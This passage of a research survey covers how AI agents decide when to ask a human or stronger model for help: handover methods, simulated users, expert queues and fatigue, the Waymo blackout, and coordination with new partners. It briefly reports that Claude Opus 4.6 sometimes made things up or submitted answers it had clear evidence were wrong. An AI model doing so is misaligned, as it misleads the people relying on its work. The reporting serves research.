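The real test used two coding models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 257 short programming problems. The small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. The large model solved only 54 of the 97 problems that the small one failed, so the system could reach at most 83.3% with perfect handovers. Shaikh estimated B_t from running averages of the entropy, the probability of each chosen token, and the gap between the two most likely tokens. With a constant threshold of 0.5, the system solved 74.7% of the problems and handed over 37%, on average 29% of the way through the answer.

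Shaikh had published three predictions beforehand:

- Handing over mid-answer would beat two alternatives at equal cost: choosing a model before starting, and checking the small model's confidence after it finishes. It did beat the second, reaching 75% accuracy with 30% fewer tokens. Shaikh didn't test the first.
- The estimate would get better at telling successes from failures as the answer went on. Its AUROC rose from 0.51, about the same as guessing, to 0.76.
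- The advantage would shrink as the estimates became less accurate. Shaikh hasn't tested this on real models.

The token counts understate how much computing the system uses. It used slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone, but each token from the large model takes nearly five times as much computing. The test also didn't use the optimal rule, whose thresholds change, so we don't know whether that rule beats a well-chosen constant threshold outside the simulation, or by how much.

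B_t comes from the small model's own graded answers, so the developer needs the stronger model only to estimate q and the cost of a handover.

### Comparing the present with past failures

Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, apply a similar idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A small open model starts each task, and Claude Opus 5 takes over for the rest of it if the small model seems to be failing. The developer first runs the small model alone on a set of reference tasks, and stores its internal activity at each step with a label for success or failure. In use, the system computes

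(distance from past successes)² − (distance from past failures)²

using a Mahalanobis distance, and hands over if the result is too high. Unlike a detector of unfamiliar states, this score is high only if the current state looks more like failure than success.

With one Qwen model, success on the OSWorld benchmark rose from 37.4% to 73.7%, about the same as Opus 5 alone (72.9%), and the cost per task was 41 cents instead of 51. Part of that gain came from a separate feature that lets the small model keep monitoring after the handover and make Opus reconsider an action. Without this feature, success was 67.9%. Random handovers at about the same rate gave 61.7%, so choosing when to hand over seems to have added about six percentage points.

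This gain is useful even though the step-by-step score is a weak signal, with an AUROC of only about 0.6 in the two models for which Wang and colleagues report it. The method also still relies partly on the expert, because Opus 5 judged which parts of the reference runs had succeeded.

*Sibyl* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer with access to the expert can find the steps where an agent should ask for help. The method takes runs that a 0.6-billion-parameter model failed and gets one action from a large model at every step. Wherever the two models disagree, it replays the run with the large model's action at that step and lets the small model finish. If that single change makes the run succeed, the step becomes a training example of when to ask. Ordinary logs don't record how the same run would have ended with the expert's action.

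After further reinforcement learning with the large model available to call, the small model completed 95.2% of simulated household tasks with 0.8 calls per task, and 80.4% of online shopping tasks with 3.9 calls per task. Finding the examples is expensive, because a thousand failed runs of 20 steps each would need 20,000 calls, which would cost $2,400 at the earlier price of 12 cents per call.

### Practising with simulated people

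*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that when the expert is a person, every trial conversation in reinforcement learning would take a participant's time. Developers therefore use language models to simulate people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses the term "offline training" for this, in the same sense as this report.

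HiL-Bench, a benchmark by Elfeki and colleagues, tests coding agents that lack facts rather than skill. In each of its 300 software engineering and database query tasks, human annotators removed essential information or made it unclear, leaving an average of about four gaps per task. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, a Llama model that returns a stored answer if the question targets one of the gaps and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. When people checked the Llama model's judgements, they found that it had accepted 91% of the relevant questions, and that 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant.

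With all the information supplied, four leading models from early 2026 solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the software tasks, given three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, they solved 5–39% of the database tasks and 1–9% of the software tasks, while GPT-5.5, tested later, solved 27% and 32%. Many gaps in the information became apparent only after the agent had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had just the task description.

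Agents also didn't always ask when they noticed a problem. Elfeki and colleagues examined 20 database failures in which Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In eight of them, the model had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and could have asked, but submitted the answer anyway.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model separately on 120 tasks of each kind. The reward was 0.3 for a question that targeted a gap and −0.1 for a useless or repeated one, plus a final reward equal to the fraction of gaps the model had asked about. Both its questions and its success rate improved on new tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model had learned a general skill of spotting missing information. However, each test set had only 30 tasks.

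Under this reward, finding a new gap in a task with four gaps earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. That threshold might suit a cheap, patient expert, but a developer whose expert charges $250 an hour would need a larger penalty for useless questions.

### How closely do simulated people resemble real ones?

A stored list of answers is enough when each gap has one correct answer, but conversation is harder to imitate. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline or shop customers in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks and the same customer-service agent to 31 simulated customers.

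Each simulator received a score out of 100 for how closely its behaviour, its ratings of the agent and the agent's success rate matched those seen with people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people, compared with each other, scored 92.7. The simulators were too helpful. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and simulators tended to give all their details at once. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

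An agent that trains with such customers gets little practice at asking, because they tell it everything first. Training with less forthcoming customers did not improve success in *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study gave each sentence of a simulated customer's replies a 40% chance of being replaced by a marker for inaudible speech. With these gaps, the success rate of an agent trained with clear customers fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on one benchmark. An agent trained with the gaps did no better, at 39.2%. Telling agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a gap, but hardly changed their success rate.

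Making the agent write down, before each action, what the task needed, what was missing and how it was filling the gap did seem to help. The training method could then compare attempts that had reached the same situation and reward the better move. On a second benchmark, this raised success with the inaudible customers from 72.0% to 76.8% for a small model and from 74.8% to 81.5% for a larger one. These gains are uncertain because three repeats of one ordinary training run differed by 6.1 points.

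In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) had 283 people use writing tasks to compare assistants that had been trained with simulated users. Training with a language model told to act like a user had no detectable effect, with people preferring the resulting assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time. The figure was 58% when the simulated user was a model trained on real people's messages to chatbots. In a separate automated test, using a larger role-playing model did not produce a better assistant, but using a larger model trained on human messages did.

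Training on human data doesn't guarantee a good simulator for every task. UserLM-8B, which also learned from real chatbot conversations, scored only 62.0 in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, probably because it was poor at following detailed instructions about which customer to play. A developer would need messages from people doing the same kind of task, which developers training an agent without a live expert often don't have.

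Testing an assistant with a second simulator can at least reveal that it has adapted too closely to the first. Suh and colleagues found that an assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator scored 88.5 out of 100 with that simulator, but 73.0 with an unfamiliar simulator based on human messages. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator scored 88.7 with the simplest simulator and 82.8 with the unfamiliar one.

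## What changes when the expert is a busy, fallible person?

Danesh and colleagues gave their agents an expert that had trained on the test tasks, was rarely wrong, answered at once, was always available and cost the same for every step. They say that modelling the expert isn't their main focus. A dependable expert also makes the results easier to interpret, because if an agent does badly, the likely cause is poor judgement of its own abilities. Much of the theory, including DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold rule, makes similar assumptions.

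A real operator may be busy with another robot, tired, off shift or mistaken. Four papers from 2026 each deal with one of these problems.

### Waiting in a queue

*To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers a stream of questions and can pass any of them to a pool of experts. These questions join a queue, and each one incurs a penalty for every round it waits, so the penalty for asking depends on how many questions are already waiting.

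Let c_e be the cost of a wrong answer. Let M(b) be the full cost of asking when b questions are waiting, which includes the expert's fee and the expected cost of the extra waiting. The system should ask when its chance of being right is below

1 − M(b)/c_e.

This is the earlier threshold rule with M(b) in place of a fixed fee. In the main experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each round of waiting costs 0.03. The experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. If waiting were free, the threshold would be 75%. For the last question of a session, when nothing else will arrive, the formula gives these thresholds:

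| Questions already waiting | Expected wait | Full cost of asking | Ask if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 rounds | 0.31 | 69% |
| 4 | 13.3 rounds | 0.65 | 35% |
| 7 | 21.9 rounds | 0.91 | 9% |

The queue holds eight questions, so when it is full the system has to answer without the expert. Asking earlier in the session also delays questions that arrive later.

The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, which it measures by generating 20 answers and counting how many agree. It finds out whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it, so a few lucky early results can leave its accuracy estimate permanently too high. Suppose the model is right half the time at some confidence level, but the first three answers that experts review are all correct. A system that uses the plain average would estimate 100% accuracy,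 stop asking for reviews and never correct the estimate.

Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PBD, instead estimates accuracy as the lowest value reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. In a run of 100,000 rounds, the estimate is about 1% after three correct answers out of three and 76% after 50 out of 50. The system therefore asks often at first and less often as evidence accumulates.

They tested this on two sets of maths problems and one of medical exam questions, with a simulated queue and experts who were always right. A variant of KL-PBD did best in all six combinations of model and dataset. They also tried a system that takes agreement at face value, so that 80% agreement counts as an 80% chance of being right. That system learns nothing from the experts. On the maths problems it was generally competitive with KL-PBD. On the medical questions, agreement said little about accuracy,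 and the system's excess cost was 20 to 65 times that of the best variant. (The excess is measured against a rule that knows the model's true accuracy at each level.)

A developer can therefore prepare an agent for a queue without a live expert if the agent's confidence scores are reliable. Test questions with known answers would be enough to check the scores, if they are similar to the real questions.

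### Getting tired

Asking too often can also make the expert less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates an expert whose accuracy rises, peaks and then declines as they handle more cases. In one example curve for a session of 200 images, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after ten cases, then falls to 85% after 75 cases and about 70% after 120. Only the cases that the system hands over tire the expert, so unnecessary questions can make later answers less accurate.

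The FALCON method trains a deferral policy by reinforcement learning. The policy receives each image and the number of cases the expert has already handled, and it must keep the expert's share of the work within set limits. Each training session uses a new random fatigue curve. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of everyday objects in 100 classes, the simulated experts started at 70–90% accuracy and could eventually fall to 40–50%. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 65%, so late in a session the system could do better by leaving even fairly hard images to the classifier.

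The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over every possible division of work between the classifier and the expert. None of the systems had trained specifically on the curve used in the test.

| Expert's pattern | FALCON | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Normal fatigue | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Rapid fatigue | 71.7% | 67.5% |

FALCON can be trained without answers from a real expert, using correctly labelled images and a plausible range of fatigue curves. But the policy's only information about the expert is how many cases they have handled. It gets no feedback on whether their answers were right, so it can't distinguish someone who tires quickly from someone who can work all day.

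Zhang and colleagues also tried a fatigue curve based on a study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did better than the other methods, though the expert was simulated. Their fatigue model treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery until the next session, whereas a real operator might recover during a quiet half hour.

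### Changing shifts

A rule that sends certain cases to a particular expert fails when that expert is unavailable. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that receives a list of available experts before each decision, then either labels the case itself or picks someone on the list. Afterwards it learns only whether its choice was right, so if it asks Anna, it doesn't find out what Ben would have said.

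To keep learning about everyone, the system sometimes acts at random and gives those results extra weight, much as DeSalvo and colleagues do with their sampled answers. Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the total excess loss over T decisions grows roughly as T^(2/3). The average excess loss per decision therefore shrinks as T grows, but halving it takes eight times as many decisions.

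One test of the method used 100,000 news stories in four categories. Each of three simulated experts knew two of the categories and guessed at the others. The experts' availability and the categories they knew changed during the run. The system mostly sent stories to experts who could classify them, and its accuracy rose as the experts changed. In a separate test with image labels from real people, it did better than a baseline that relied on confidence.

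The random choices would be hard to accept in many jobs. Under Dang and colleagues' schedule, the system chose at random for about 6,100 of the 100,000 stories, and some of those choices were guesses at the category. That is tolerable in a news archive, but a hospital couldn't let software guess diagnoses to find out which radiologist is best. The hospital could have the software choose at random only among qualified radiologists, though the proof doesn't cover that version.

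### Correcting the expert's answer

Experts can also be wrong in predictable ways. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), the agent may adjust an expert's answer before using it. Suppose a weather forecaster is always about 2 degrees too high, with a further random error of 0.5 degrees, and the agent's own forecasts are typically off by 1.5 degrees. If loss is the squared error, the average loss is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 for the forecaster's answer and 2.25 for the agent's own. An agent that has to use the answer unchanged should never ask. If it can subtract the 2 degrees, the loss falls to 0.25, and asking is worthwhile at any fee below 2.

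The agent has to learn the correction while deciding whether the expert's answers are worth requesting. Its early corrections are poor, so a useful expert looks less useful than they are. If the agent stops asking then, it never improves the correction. Montreuil and colleagues' method, Response-Aware UCB, therefore estimates an expert's value optimistically while evidence is limited.

On four data streams, three based on real temperature records, its total cost was 2–7% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used answers unchanged. When the fee on one stream rose fiftyfold, the share of rounds on which it asked fell from 96% to 0.1%.

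The experts in these tests were forecasting models and simulated sensors, which may have steadier biases than people do. The method also needs the true outcome after every round, whether or not the agent asked the expert. That outcome is easy to get for tomorrow's temperature but much harder to get for a diagnosis. The method corrects numbers, so it would have to be redesigned for an operator who gives instructions such as "back up and go round the van".

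### Which methods still work without a live expert

| Problem | What the system must observe in use | Can the developer train it without the expert? |
|---|---|---|
| Queues | The queue's length and, for KL-PBD, the expert's reviews | Only if the agent's confidence is already reliable |
| Fatigue | How many cases the expert has handled | Yes, with simulated fatigue |
| Turnover | Who is available and whether the chosen answer was right | No, because it learns each expert's strengths from results |
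| Correctable errors | The expert's answer and the true outcome | No, because the errors belong to a particular expert |

Except for FALCON, the methods as published learn from real answers after deployment, so their training isn't strictly expert-free. That may be a reasonable compromise, because the expert is answering questions that come up in the work anyway. A developer with an archive of a forecaster's past answers and the actual temperatures could also calculate the first corrections before the agent asks any questions.

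### When every agent asks at once

Distribution shift makes limited expert capacity a much bigger problem. On an ordinary day, one robot gets stuck behind a van and another loses its connection, and the operators deal with these problems one after another. But an unusual event can put hundreds of agents in an unfamiliar situation at once.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area at the time (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). The cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a person to confirm. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. It also said that delays in answering them added to the congestion (statement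 quoted in Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. and resumed it the next day. The company said it had set up the confirmation process during its early deployment. A cautious rule adds little work for the operators when only a few cars share them, but it can overwhelm them when the fleet is large.

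An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 800 cars share ten operators, and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the operators can answer 20 questions a minute. If each car asks once an hour, about 13 questions arrive per minute and most cars get a quick reply. Now suppose that during a blackout every car needs to ask a question after every five minutes of driving. The operators can still answer only 20 a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 40 minutes, driving for five and waiting for about 35. At any moment, roughly seven out of eight cars are stopped, many of them at junctions.

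Answering all these questions promptly would take about 80 operators. Keeping the other 70 on standby around the clock would cost about $21 million a year at $35 an hour, which is a lot for an event that might happen once a year. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told reporters that the federal government should nevertheless make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Calling in staff who have other duties would be cheaper, but they would take time to arrive.

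The agents could also ask for help less often as the queue grows, as Saketos and colleagues recommend. In their model, though, questions arrive independently and a given confidence level always implies the same accuracy. A blackout can violate both assumptions. The agents would then act alone most often when their confidence scores are least reliable. Pulling over is safer for a single car, but hundreds of parked cars can also block a street.

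A better response may be to take advantage of how alike the questions are. If 500 cars send queries about whether a signal is really dark, one operator could confirm the blackout for the whole district and let the cars treat every dark signal there as a four-way stop. A surge of questions like this would never appear in a rehearsal with one agent at a time, but a developer can rehearse it without real operators by running many simulated agents that share a few simulated experts and then changing the conditions for all the agents at once.

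Operators can confirm that a traffic light is out, but they have little useful advice for some problems, such as a flooded street. Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026 after several cars got stuck in a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### Practising with many simulated partners

Even a rested, available expert has habits that the agent has never encountered. Researchers on *zero-shot coordination* study how an agent can work with a new partner without further training. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) explain that this is hard because agents that train together adapt to each other, so a new partner takes the team into situations that neither agent practised.

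They illustrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters, and Bob tries to guess the number. There are 24 ways to give each number its own letter. A pair that trains together settles on one of them and can then play perfectly, but a Bob from another pair may misread every letter.

The usual remedy is to build a varied pool of simulated partners, then train one agent to work with all of them. One way to build the pool is to train several pairs from different random starts and save copies from the beginning, middle and end of training, which gives partners with different levels of skill. Another is to give each partner its own small extra rewards, so that one tends to fetch plates, say, and another avoids it.

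In the guessing game, Ni and colleagues found that such an agent fell behind as the pool grew, because it settled on a compromise instead of adapting to each partner. They instead group similar partners, train a specialist for each group, and choose between the specialists by inferring what the new partner intends to do.

The same idea could benefit an agent that asks for help. In a rehearsal with a weakened novice, the developer could use several simulated experts that differ in skill, speed and where they return control. FALCON already does this for fatigue.

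### A test with people

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested this kind of training on human players. The researchers used a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver orders against the clock. Their agent, TALENTS, learned entirely from simulated partners:

1. A pool of simulated players played together, and a neural network learned to summarise each player's style and predict their next actions.
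2. The researchers sorted the styles into groups.
3. The network generated partners from each group, and the agent learned to work with them while being told which group its partner came from.

The agent isn't told which group a new partner belongs to, so it has to infer the group from the partner's actions. At every step it predicts what a partner from each group would do, then compares those predictions with what the partner did. Suppose it considers two groups equally likely, and the partner does something that had a 60% probability under the first and 20% under the second. With the simplest settings, the weight the agent gives the first group rises from 50% to 75%. The agent then moves the weights slightly back towards an equal split. Without that step, a long run of evidence could push a group's weight so close to zero that the agent would be slow to notice if the partner changed style.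 When the researchers swapped the simulated partner halfway through a game, a version without this step did worse in the second half.

The researchers recruited 119 people online, who each played three four-minute rounds with three different agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents, one of which had simply trained with the whole pool. Players also rated TALENTS above that agent on trust and on how smoothly the team worked. The researchers slowed all the agents to human speed, since people take only three or four actions in the time an agent takes ten.

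Varied partners can also make training less effective. In a kitchen called Forced Coordination, each cook has separate duties, so neither can make up for a bad partner. After both agents had trained with the most varied pool, TALENTS scored 57 there with simulated partners, while the simpler agent scored 79. The researchers think TALENTS spent too much of its training with unhelpful partners and earned too few rewards to learn the job well. A developer who adds incompetent experts to a rehearsal could run into the same problem.

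The study is an easier test than YRC-0 because only the partner was new. The agents had trained in the same kitchens, with the same recipes and rules, so they already knew what each action would lead to. If a player walked past the onions, the agent could treat that as a clue about the player's style. A delivery robot in a new city would find its operator's choices harder to interpret. If the operator sends it the long way round, the operator may prefer wide streets, or the bridge on the short route may be closed. If the bridge is closed but the robot assumes the operator prefers wide streets and takes back control too soon, it will drive to the closed bridge.
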